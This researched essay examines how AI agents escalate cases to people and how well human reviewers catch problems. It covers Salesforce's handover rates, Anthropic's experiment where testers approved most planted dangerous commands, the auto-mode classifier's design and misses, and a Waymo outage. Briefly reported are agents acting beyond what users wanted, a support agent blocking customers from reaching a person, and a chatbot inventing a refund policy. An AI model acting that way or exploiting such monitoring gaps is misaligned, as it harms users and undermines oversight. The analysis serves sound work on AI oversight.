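The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench answers at once, knows every missing fact and gives the exact value the agent needs. Real people were less reliable in Zhou's (2026) *From Questions to Decisions*, a study in which 19 people worked with agents on planning tasks such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The participants knew facts that were missing from the agent's records, but after an agent proposed a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it. A simulated user that Zhou had not adjusted to match people's behaviour left it out only 7% of the time.

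For example, an agent might put a nurse on a night shift when she is on leave, and the ward manager may reply only that the rota won't work. The agent then has to ask why. Tests with an ideal colleague don't measure how well an agent does this, so they may overestimate how well it would work with people. Nineteen participants can't represent every workplace, but the difference between 43% and 7% is large. Zhou used the participants' replies to build a more realistic simulated user.

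Zhou also tested whether agents could tell important facts from unimportant ones. Each task left out some facts that would change the best plan and others, similarly worded, that would not. Four leading models uncovered 39% to 52% of the important facts and 32% to 41% of the unimportant ones, so they chose questions only slightly better than if they had ignored what mattered to the plan.

In other ways HiL-Bench is harder than real work. The simulated colleague rejects broad questions such as "Is there anything else I should know?", which a helpful person might answer. The annotators also excluded gaps that an experienced programmer could fill with a standard choice, such as trying a failed connection three times. Guessing is often reasonable in such cases, so the benchmark probably makes guessing look more dangerous than it usually is. An agent that scores 40% on HiL-Bench would not necessarily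 fail 60% of a company's tasks.

Somebody also knew the answer to every planted gap in advance, because the researchers could not have scored the agents otherwise. The simulated colleague in HiL-Bench could not answer a question about a gap that the annotators had overlooked. An agent processing the kidney donor's insurance application could ask why she had the surgery, which the online form cannot do. But the form would look complete to the agent too, and the insurer's rule for kidney surgery would already supply a price, so the agent might not see a reason to ask.

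## What does an agent's escalation rate show?

Researchers who plant gaps in a benchmark know when an agent should have asked for help, but a company running an agent usually knows only how often it asked. Salesforce (2026), which sells customer-service agents to other companies, reported in August that its agents passed 32% of conversations to a person. This rate held steady while the agents took on 170 times as many conversations.

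The data come only from businesses that used agents every month from February 2025 to April 2026. This excludes companies that tried an agent and dropped it, so the data may make the product look better than it is. Salesforce's announcement describes the growth as a rise in the number of chats, but its web page for the same data says the agents' share of all service sessions rose more than 170-fold. That would mean the agents began with less than 0.6% of sessions, since a share can't exceed 100%.

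Salesforce says the agents solved seven in ten chats without human help. That is close to the 68% they didn't escalate, so "solved" may only mean that no employee took over. The company presents the steady results as proof that agents can take on more work without making service worse, but it doesn't report whether the agents escalated the right chats.

### Two agents with the same rate

Suppose a shoe shop and a bookshop each have an agent that handles 1,000 conversations, of which 200 need a person. Both agents escalate 320 conversations, or 32%.

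| | Shoe shop | Bookshop |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations escalated | 320 | 320 |
| Escalated and needed a person | 190 | 100 |
| Unnecessary escalations | 130 | 220 |
| Missed exceptions | 10 | 100 |

The bookshop's agent misses ten times as many exceptions and also wastes more of the shop's employees' time. It still does better than chance, because escalating 320 conversations at random would catch only about 64 of the 200 exceptions.

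In both shops, unnecessary escalations outnumber missed exceptions by 120, because the difference always equals the number of conversations escalated minus the number that need a person, here 320 − 200. The escalation rate therefore determines the difference between the two kinds of mistake, but not how many there are of either. A very low rate can still show that an agent misses many exceptions. If an agent escalated only 5% of these conversations, it would miss at least 150 of the 200 exceptions. But a company can only work this out if it knows roughly how many conversations need a person.

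A steady rate has the same weakness. An update could make the shoe shop's agent as bad as the bookshop's without changing its 32%.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares how often Claude Code stops to ask the user a question with how often the user interrupts it. Across 500,000 sessions, both happened more often on harder tasks, but Claude's questions increased faster. On the most complex tasks, Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it.

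It is mildly encouraging that Claude asks more questions about hard tasks, since an agent that couldn't tell them from easy ones would have less reason to do so. But neither the rate of questions nor the rate of interruptions measures how accurately Claude judges when to ask. The question rate includes unnecessary questions, and if Claude carries on when it should ask, the user may not notice in time to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks.

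Claude classified its own reasons for stopping in a sample of 500,000 completed turns, where a turn is the work it does before stopping. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 12% were to ask for missing passwords or other access. In a separate sample of interruptions by users, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

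Interruptions also depend on how people supervise the agent. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupted around 9%. As they gained experience, users also let Claude act without approving each step more often, from about 20% of sessions when they were new to over 40% by their 750th session. A beginner who approves every action can reject a bad one before it happens, and so has less need to interrupt.

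The trend can even reverse depending on what a company counts. Anthropic looked at individual actions by agents its customers built, and found that people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. A complex task has more steps, and checking every step is less practical. If a person checks one of two steps in a short task and four of 40 in a long one, the long task gets more checks but has a much lower rate.

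Anthropic's figures for its own staff are more useful because they include an outcome. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. The success rate isn't independent evidence, because Claude judged which tasks had succeeded. Without it, though, the fall in interventions could have meant that employees had stopped paying attention.

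### A handover rate of 1%

A low escalation rate can be misleading, as Salesforce found after introducing an agent on its own help site in October 2024. According to VentureBeat, employees celebrated when the agent handed over only 1% of conversations, but then they read the conversations and found that it kept trying to help frustrated customers who wanted a person. Salesforce made it easier to reach a person, and the rate rose to about 5%. Its chief digital officer said that customer satisfaction also rose.

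The 1% had been a target. Jim Roth, who runs customer support at Salesforce, wrote that "we’d made it too difficult for customers to reach a human", according to ITWeb.

In *Salesforce Crosses 1 Million Agentforce Conversations*, the executive who told VentureBeat about the high fives gives a different history, saying that the rate was 26% at launch and that Salesforce drove it down to 5%. Both accounts could be true if the rate fell from 26% to 1% and then rose again, but neither mentions this. Some of the early handovers were unnecessary. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* explains that the agent mistook requests for help with customers' own "live chat" for requests to talk to an employee. Fixing that mistake would have lowered the rate and improved the service. The rate also fell when frustrated customers were kept from reaching a person, which made the service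 worse.

The 5% escalation rate on Salesforce's help site is also far below the 32% among the businesses that use its agents. A question about how to use software may be much easier to handle than a refund dispute, so the difference doesn't show that either rate is too high or too low.

The mix of cases can change the rate within a single company too. Suppose a shop's agent escalates 10% of questions about deliveries and 80% of complaints about faulty goods. If complaints make up 30% of conversations and delivery questions the rest, the overall rate is 31%. Before Christmas, customers ask so many questions about deliveries that complaints fall to 15% of conversations. The overall rate drops to 20.5%, even though the agent still escalates the same share of each kind of case.

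### Customers who give up

A customer who gives up and closes the chat doesn't add to the escalation rate, and may count as a success. SparrowDesk, which sells customer-service software, assumes that its agent has resolved a conversation if the customer leaves and doesn't reply within 24 hours. Intercom, a larger vendor, has a similar rule for its agent, Fin. Intercom's staff explain in the forum thread *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that the company bills a conversation as a resolution when the customer "gets an answer and doesn’t ask for further help".

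When a user stops replying, the answer has often worked, because few people come back to say so. But figures for Salesforce's help site suggest that some conversations end without a solution or a handover. VentureBeat reports that the site's agent resolved 84% of queries and handed over about 5%. If both figures cover the same conversations, about 11% were neither resolved nor handed over.

Inexperienced users may be especially likely to give up. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined programming sessions that ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test. Users who appeared to be novices at the task abandoned 19% of these sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. Anthropic counted a session as abandoned if it failed and produced no code. Customer service is a different setting, but if confused customers also leave sooner, an agent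 could have a low escalation rate because it serves them badly.

A vendor that charges for each resolution has a reason to prefer that customers leave quietly, because it earns money when they do and may earn nothing when the agent hands over the case. The company that bought the agent also saves an employee's time, so only the customer is worse off straight away. Intercom has since announced that it will charge for "outcomes", which it counts when Fin completes an action that the buyer configured. This can include workflows that bring in a person when necessary, so the vendor no longer has to lose income on a planned handover.

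A vendor can also raise its resolution rate by changing the definition. Intercom used to divide Fin's resolutions by all the conversations in which Fin was active, including some in which it never had a chance to answer. It now leaves those out. If Fin resolved 540 of 1,000 conversations and had no chance to answer in 100 of them, its rate would rise from 54% to 60% without any change in the agent. The new definition is a fairer measure of how well Fin answers, but a company that compared rates from before and after the change could mistake the increase for progress.

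### When support work returned to people

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had claimed that chatbots were handling two thirds of its customer-service conversations, according to Gizmodo. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that Klarna was recruiting staff so that customers could always reach a person.

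If the remaining third of conversations went to employees, Klarna's escalation rate was close to the 32% that Salesforce presents as a success. But the reversal started small, with two new freelance support workers, and a spokesperson said the company was "very much still AI-first". Difficulty reaching a person may not have been the main problem. When the technology writer Gergely Orosz tested the chatbot in 2024, it recited the company's documents and quickly passed him to a person.

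The dispute at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia was about how many calls still reached employees. In June 2025 the bank introduced a voice bot that asked callers what they needed and passed them to a specialist where appropriate, according to iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles*. A month later the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs. ITPro reports that the bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week.

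Employees, however, told the Finance Sector Union about rising call volumes, offers of overtime and team leaders answering phones, according to *WIN*, a post on the union's website. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised. It told Information Age that its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that the jobs were not redundant. The union says the bank refused to be open about its call volumes, so it is hard to tell whether the bot performed badly or more customers were calling for other reasons.

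A falling escalation rate doesn't by itself show that fewer employees are needed, because staffing depends on the number of calls that reach people. If a bot escalates half of 10,000 calls, employees answer 5,000. If the rate then falls to 40% while calls rise to 14,000, they answer 5,600.

Companies have continued to rehire after cutting jobs because of AI, but it is hard to know how common this is, according to Bussewitz's *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants workers back* (2026). Companies don't always publicise such reversals, so Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank may not be typical.

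### What to report beside the rate

Salesforce's support team doesn't treat a handover as a failure. It tracks resolution rates, escalation levels, response times and the number of conversations. These measures are reasonable, but if a resolution only means that no employee took over, the shoe shop and the bookshop could get identical scores on all four. A company could tell them apart by also recording the following.

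| What to report | How to find out |
|---|---|
| Missed exceptions | Read a random sample of the conversations that the agent kept |
| Unnecessary escalations | Ask the employee who took over whether the agent could have finished |
| Who initiated the handover | Record whether it was the agent, the customer or a fixed rule |
| What happened next | Check whether the problem was solved and whether the customer came back |

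Reading every conversation is easy at first. Salesforce's help site had about 126 in its first week, and the team read them all. By the following summer it had 45,000 a week, and a company with that many would have to rely on samples.

An agent can get credit for exceptions that customers noticed, so it matters who started the handover. Suppose the shoe shop's agent handed over 150 of its 190 real exceptions only after the customer insisted on a person. It recognised just 40 itself, and would do much worse with customers who don't know that something is wrong. Air Canada's chatbot, for example, made up a refund policy, and the airline had to pay the customer $880. A customer who believes such an answer has no reason to ask for an employee.

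Some customers ask for a person even though the agent could have handled their case. These escalations are unnecessary, but refusing them would repeat Salesforce's mistake. A company should therefore count them separately from the cases its agent handed over without being asked.

Checking what happens after a chat can reveal problems that neither the agent nor the customer noticed during it. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* (2026), a user of Intercom's software asks for a report on customers who start a new conversation within a set time. The user points out that even customers who confirm that an answer helped may later discover it was wrong. Some returning customers may have a new question, so someone would still need to check whether both conversations are about the same problem.

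The company also has to check whether customers come back through other channels. According to *Does anyone track whether customers come back on a different channel* (2026), another thread on Intercom's forum, Intercom cancels a resolution if the customer reopens the same conversation. But if the customer phones instead, a company that doesn't connect its chat and phone records may count the chat as a success and the call as a new problem.

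## Do reviewers catch the problem when a case reaches them?

Escalating the right cases does little good if the reviewer doesn't notice what is wrong with them. In 2022 a trader at Citigroup in London saw two warnings about an order that was more than 7,000 times too large, and approved it both times.

### An order for $444 billion

On 2 May 2022 the trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which fined the bank, explains that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so the basket came to $444 billion.

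The trader did check the value, but the field they checked relied on a price feed, which was down. Without a price, the software multiplied the quantity by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's parallel *Final Notice* (2024) says that 65 reported hard blocks, which traders could not override. The rest reported soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all at once without scrolling down.

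| | Value of orders |
|---|---|
| Intended | $58 million |
| Entered | $444 billion |
| Blocked before trading began | $255 billion |
| Sent on for sale during the day | $189 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled | $1.4 billion |

Many of the warnings were about single orders worth more than $50 million. The average order in the basket the trader intended would have been about $166,000, so a correct basket would almost certainly have produced no such warnings. Reading one of them carefully could have revealed the mistake. The warning about the basket's total was at the bottom of the list and gave no amount because of the missing price.

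A shorter list might not have been enough for the trader to catch the problem. A second pop-up showed a single total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The trader had just seen a figure that seemed to confirm the order, and so may have treated both pop-ups as formalities.

Two monitoring teams didn't help either. One had taken over from absent colleagues eight minutes before the first pop-up and did not escalate 284 alerts about the orders. The other team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, and the team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled. The trader had found the mistake on a separate screen, which showed that the desk's overall position would gain from falling prices when it was supposed to gain from rising ones. This check worked because the trader could compare the position with an expectation that didn't depend on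 the mistaken entry.

The incident cost Citigroup $48 million, plus fines that also covered other weaknesses in its controls. Since 2013, its New York desk had used a limit that cancelled any basket above a set total without asking the trader, but the London desk had none. The FCA says such a limit would have prevented the incident, and Citigroup added one 11 days after it. No trader needs to sell $444 billion of shares in one basket, so there was no reason to ask a person to decide.

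### One dangerous command among safe ones

Anthropic ran an experiment to measure how often people catch a dangerous action in Claude Code, which can ask the user to approve a command before running it (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to use the agent in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it caused no harm, because only the text had changed.

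The testers blocked 143 of these commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, here a language model that judges the agent's actions, blocked 937, or 89%. According to Anthropic, the classifier alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which means that both blocked 137 and about 110 got past both.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
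| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If they reviewed as they did in the experiment, having them review everything the classifier allowed would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A plausible reason is that they got into the habit of approving. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose at random when to swap in a dangerous command, and the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

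### Would people do better on their own work?

Two facts make it doubtful that ordinary users would miss 86% of dangerous commands. The testers had little reason to care, because the code was not theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic was also arguing for a new product setting.

The experiment also measured only misses, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions from the company's staff. In another test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. These were harder to judge than the experiment's commands. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.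 Employees had refused some of the 52 actions during their sessions, so people do catch some problems in their own work.

In real use, people approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of its plans. Anthropic considers this a sign that many users approve actions by reflex. That may be true, but the 97% is weak evidence for it, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if only one in 1,000 were dangerous. People may reject plans more often because plans are easier to disagree with, for example when the agent has misunderstood the task.

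Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. However, users had chosen their own settings, and a language model graded the harm.

Surveys suggest that close review is inconsistent on real projects too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, so being careful with code made little difference to how they handled actions. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents approved actions without close review more often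 than those who didn't (70% against 43%). This gives little reason to expect that warning developers would be enough, though it doesn't show that knowing about incidents makes them careless.

Reviewers did much better in an independent experiment. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent took 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these unrequested actions.

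The sessions were short, and each prompt described the action in plain language, which probably helped. The 59.6% also isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's 13.6%, because some users might welcome an unrequested action but nobody would welcome a clearly dangerous command. For example, 30 of 34 participants let the agent call the airport to confirm the flight. The two experiments suggest that people can review a short list of understandable actions moderately well but can do very poorly on a long series of technical ones.

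### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests, or to assume that all is well when it gives no warning. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a very reliable but imperfect computer aid. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring. They missed events that the aid did not flag, and sometimes followed its advice when accurate instruments contradicted it.

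Experience only partly protects reviewers from automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. They had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
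| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the software's suggestions were right, reviewers' experience made hardly any difference. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on such cases could conclude that inexperienced staff were good enough.

Overriding an alert and approving an agent's command are both the choice that lets people get on with their work, even though clinicians' habit of overriding alerts may seem to be the opposite of automation bias.

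### When problems are rare

People also miss more problems when problems are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, the volunteers gave up searching sooner.

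Experts also miss more problems when problems are rare. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, where few scans show cancer, over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases as a single set, half of which showed cancer, they missed 12%.

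Cutting unnecessary escalations may therefore help reviewers catch more real exceptions, as well as save them time. For example, a reviewer may catch more of them if they make up 15% of cases rather than 1%. But this isn't guaranteed. In another group in Yan's experiment, an automated check let harmless actions through and asked participants about only ten actions, including all seven that went too far. Participants still blocked only 53.9% of those seven.

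A run of successes can have a similar effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each did six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not reveal. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 of these defects, even though they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking them whether they were sure would have caught few of the mistakes.

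The programmers fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. This suggests that a failure makes people more careful, though perhaps only briefly.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

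In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a job can leave people less able to do the part that remains. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends most of the time watching a process that works, which people do badly, and has to take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than routine work, but the operator now has fewer chances to practise.

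Bainbridge also observed that the first operators of an automated plant had often learned to run it by hand, and that their successors would lack those skills. Life insurers face this problem now that software decides the simple applications that junior underwriters used to learn on.

Her argument drew on industrial experience, and more recent evidence from medicine supports it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the AI was introduced to 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

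Skill mattered in the programming experiment. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company that wants good reviewers should therefore keep giving them some ordinary cases to decide from start to finish, even if the software could handle them.

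### Asking users less often

Anthropic responded to careless approvals by asking users for far fewer of them. In August 2026 it made auto mode the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode, the classifier replaces most approval prompts. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), later versions start in auto mode on every plan.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit code inside the project without a check, because these actions are harmless or easy to reverse. A classifier judges riskier actions, such as running most commands. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway it toward a bad decision. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes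 back to asking the user for approval.

This rule should rarely interrupt people by accident. If the classifier wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, twenty wrong blocks would take about 5,000 actions on average. Three blocks in a row more likely mean that the agent keeps attempting something it shouldn't, or that the task requires a risky step.

But the rule responds to blocks, so it doesn't help when the classifier allows a dangerous action, which the user never sees unless something goes wrong. The handover can also come after hours of unattended work, when the user no longer knows what the agent has been doing, which is the situation Bainbridge described. Anthropic sensibly says auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure, but its own experiment suggests that an approval prompt alone does not make people careful.

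### What to tell the reviewer

A reviewer needs to know why the software stopped, what the evidence is and what the choices are. The table applies this to the electrician from the life insurance example, who did not mention diabetes although the pharmacy has a record of insulin.

| Part of the handover | What the underwriter sees |
|---|---|
| Reason | The pharmacy record contradicts the application |
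| Evidence | The prescription, with its date, beside the applicant's answer |
| Still unknown | Whether the prescription belongs to another customer |
| Options | Ask the applicant, order a test, issue, charge more or decline |
| Consequences | No cover until someone decides; a policy is hard to cancel once issued |

Many coding agents provide much less. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most approval prompts in real products show only a single-line command, which may name a program without showing what it does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported file problems caused by agents. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31. In 80, users had approved every action in advance, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts.

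Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend making an action's consequences clearer, including whether it can be undone, and letting users reject one action without rejecting the whole approach. That option would also help the underwriter, who may want a different test without declining the application. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since a user may have approved the actions out of fatigue.

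These recommendations are reasonable, but they rest mostly on what practitioners say, not on tests of which handovers help people catch mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve several risky types of action without a close look. The changes may have given them something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect changes and to look closely before approving an action.

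The stated reason for escalation can also narrow the reviewer's attention. An underwriter who reads that the pharmacy record is the problem may resolve that problem and overlook another. Showing reviewers the original records along with the software's summary helps, as does letting them consider options that aren't listed.

### Should reviewers see the machine's answer first?

Asking reviewers to record a provisional judgement before they see the AI's answer makes them less likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) found this in *Who Goes First?*, a study of 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a judgement first were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

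*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before accepting AI advice, such as having them decide first or wait for the suggestion. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but people liked them less.

The best order therefore depends on how often the machine is right. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists classified 82.3% of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Suppose they would classify 75% of the same scans correctly without a suggestion.

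| Share of suggestions that are right | Correct with the suggestion | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80.5% | 75% |
| 80% | 74.9% | 75% |
| 60% | 67.6% | 75% |

Under these assumptions, showing the suggestion helps only if it is right more than about 80% of the time. Software that escalates its least certain cases will often be less accurate than that on the cases it escalates, even if it is 95% accurate overall. For such cases, it makes sense to show the reviewer the reason and the evidence, ask for a provisional decision, and only then show the suggestion. The Swedish mammography trial used a similar order for its higher-risk images.

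This takes longer, so it suits a few difficult insurance applications better than hundreds of prompts a day. It also works only if reviewers make a real first judgement. Reviewers in a hurry may enter anything to reveal the answer, just as clinicians may choose any reason to close an alert.

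## What happens when exceptions arrive faster than people can review them?

A queue forms even when the reviewer has enough time on average, because cases arrive at random and some take much longer than others. Suppose an insurer has one reviewer, who can clear 10 cases an hour. If a case arrived exactly every seven minutes and each took six, none would wait. With irregular arrivals and review times, some cases arrive while the reviewer is still busy with earlier ones and have to wait.

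In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from a case's arrival to its completion is 1 / (m − a) hours, where m is the number of cases the reviewer can clear in an hour and a is the number that arrive.

| Arrivals per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to completion | Average number of unfinished cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 12 minutes | 1 |
| 9 | 90% | 1 hour | 9 |
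| 9.5 | 95% | 2 hours | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 10 hours | 99 |

Going from 9 to 9.9 arrivals an hour adds 10% more cases but makes the average time to clear a case ten times as long. A reviewer's 10% idle time keeps the queue short, though a manager might take it as a sign that the reviewer has too little to do. These times are long-run averages, and at 9.9 arrivals an hour the queue can take months to build up, so a team may be slow to notice that it is short of staff.

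A short surge can cause a long delay. Suppose a reviewer who clears 10 cases an hour has an empty queue, and then 30 cases an hour arrive for two hours. The reviewer clears 20 of the 60, which leaves 40. When arrivals return to their usual 9 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only one case an hour, so it takes 40 hours to clear. Another 360 cases arrive in that time, and most of them have to wait too.

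### Dark traffic lights in San Francisco

In the model, cases arrive independently, but exceptions often share a cause. Suppose each of 800 driverless cars has a 1% chance of needing help in any minute. If the cars need help independently, about eight requests arrive each minute, and almost never more than 20. If a shared problem means that all 800 cars need help in one minute out of every 100, and none do in the other 99, the average is still eight requests a minute, but a team that can handle 20 a minute will be overwhelmed.

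Something similar happened to Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, when a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had added these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

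Waymo (2026) gives the timeline in a filing to the state regulator. Some lights went dark as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above the usual level and answers slowed. The cars were designed to wait for an answer, so some stood at intersections and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended service at about 5:55 pm.

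Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) mentions more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars. Some stops were due to traffic or other drivers rather than dark lights. More than 96% of all the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so most crossings probably went smoothly.

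The failures still overloaded a second queue, Waymo's hotline for first responders. A city emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that dispatchers called the hotline 31 times in all. Waymo knows of two cars that first responders had to move themselves.

Slow answers may also have created more requests. Stanford CIS notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require freeing particular cars first. This is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case.

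According to KQED, Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars in March 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. That can be enough when cars need help at different times. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. The cars behaved as designed, but the design relied on people answering quickly.

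Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so cars there ask for confirmation less often. Both changes should help in the next power cut, but they may not if a flood or another shared problem makes hundreds of cars ask for help.

### Half the alerts on Carer's Allowance

Waymo's backlog lasted for hours, but Britain's Department for Work and Pensions left about half of one kind of Carer's Allowance case unexamined for years. The benefit supports people who care for a disabled person for at least 35 hours a week. In 2024–25 it paid £81.90 a week, but a carer who earned more than £151 a week after tax and certain expenses lost all of it. A carer who earned £1 too much every week for a year could therefore end up owing £4,259.

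Since 2018 the department has received automatic alerts from the tax authority when a carer's pay appears to be above the limit. An alert doesn't prove an overpayment, because the carer may have expenses that bring the earnings back under the limit. The National Audit Office's *Carer's Allowance* (2024) gives these figures for 2022–23.

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts received | 1.9 million |
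| Alerts that the department prioritised | 386,000 |
| Cases, after grouping alerts about the same person | 107,500 |
| Cases that staff investigated | 50,000 |
| Investigations that detected or prevented an overpayment | 12,600 |

Staff left about 57,400 cases uninvestigated. A quarter of the cases they did investigate involved an overpayment. If the same was true of the rest, they missed about 14,000 cases with overpayments.

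The department had chosen this level of staffing. Government auditors found that the department needed to investigate only about half of the alerts to meet its savings target. In the Work and Pensions Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the department's top official, Peter Schofield, said "we were only funded for 50%, and we were doing 50%". The investigations cost £2.17 million in 2022–23, so at the same cost per case, investigating the rest would have cost about £2.5 million more. The savings target did not account for the effect of growing debts on carers.

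Total overpayment debt rose from £150.2 million in 2018–19 to £251.7 million in 2023–24, and the number of people in debt rose from about 80,000 to 137,000. The neglected alerts account for only part of this increase. Some people were overpaid for other reasons, such as no longer providing care, and investigating more alerts also uncovers more debts. The average new overpayment fell from £1,471 in 2019–20 to £988 in 2023–24, but 339 of the new overpayments in 2023–24 exceeded £10,000, an amount that takes about two and a half years to build up.

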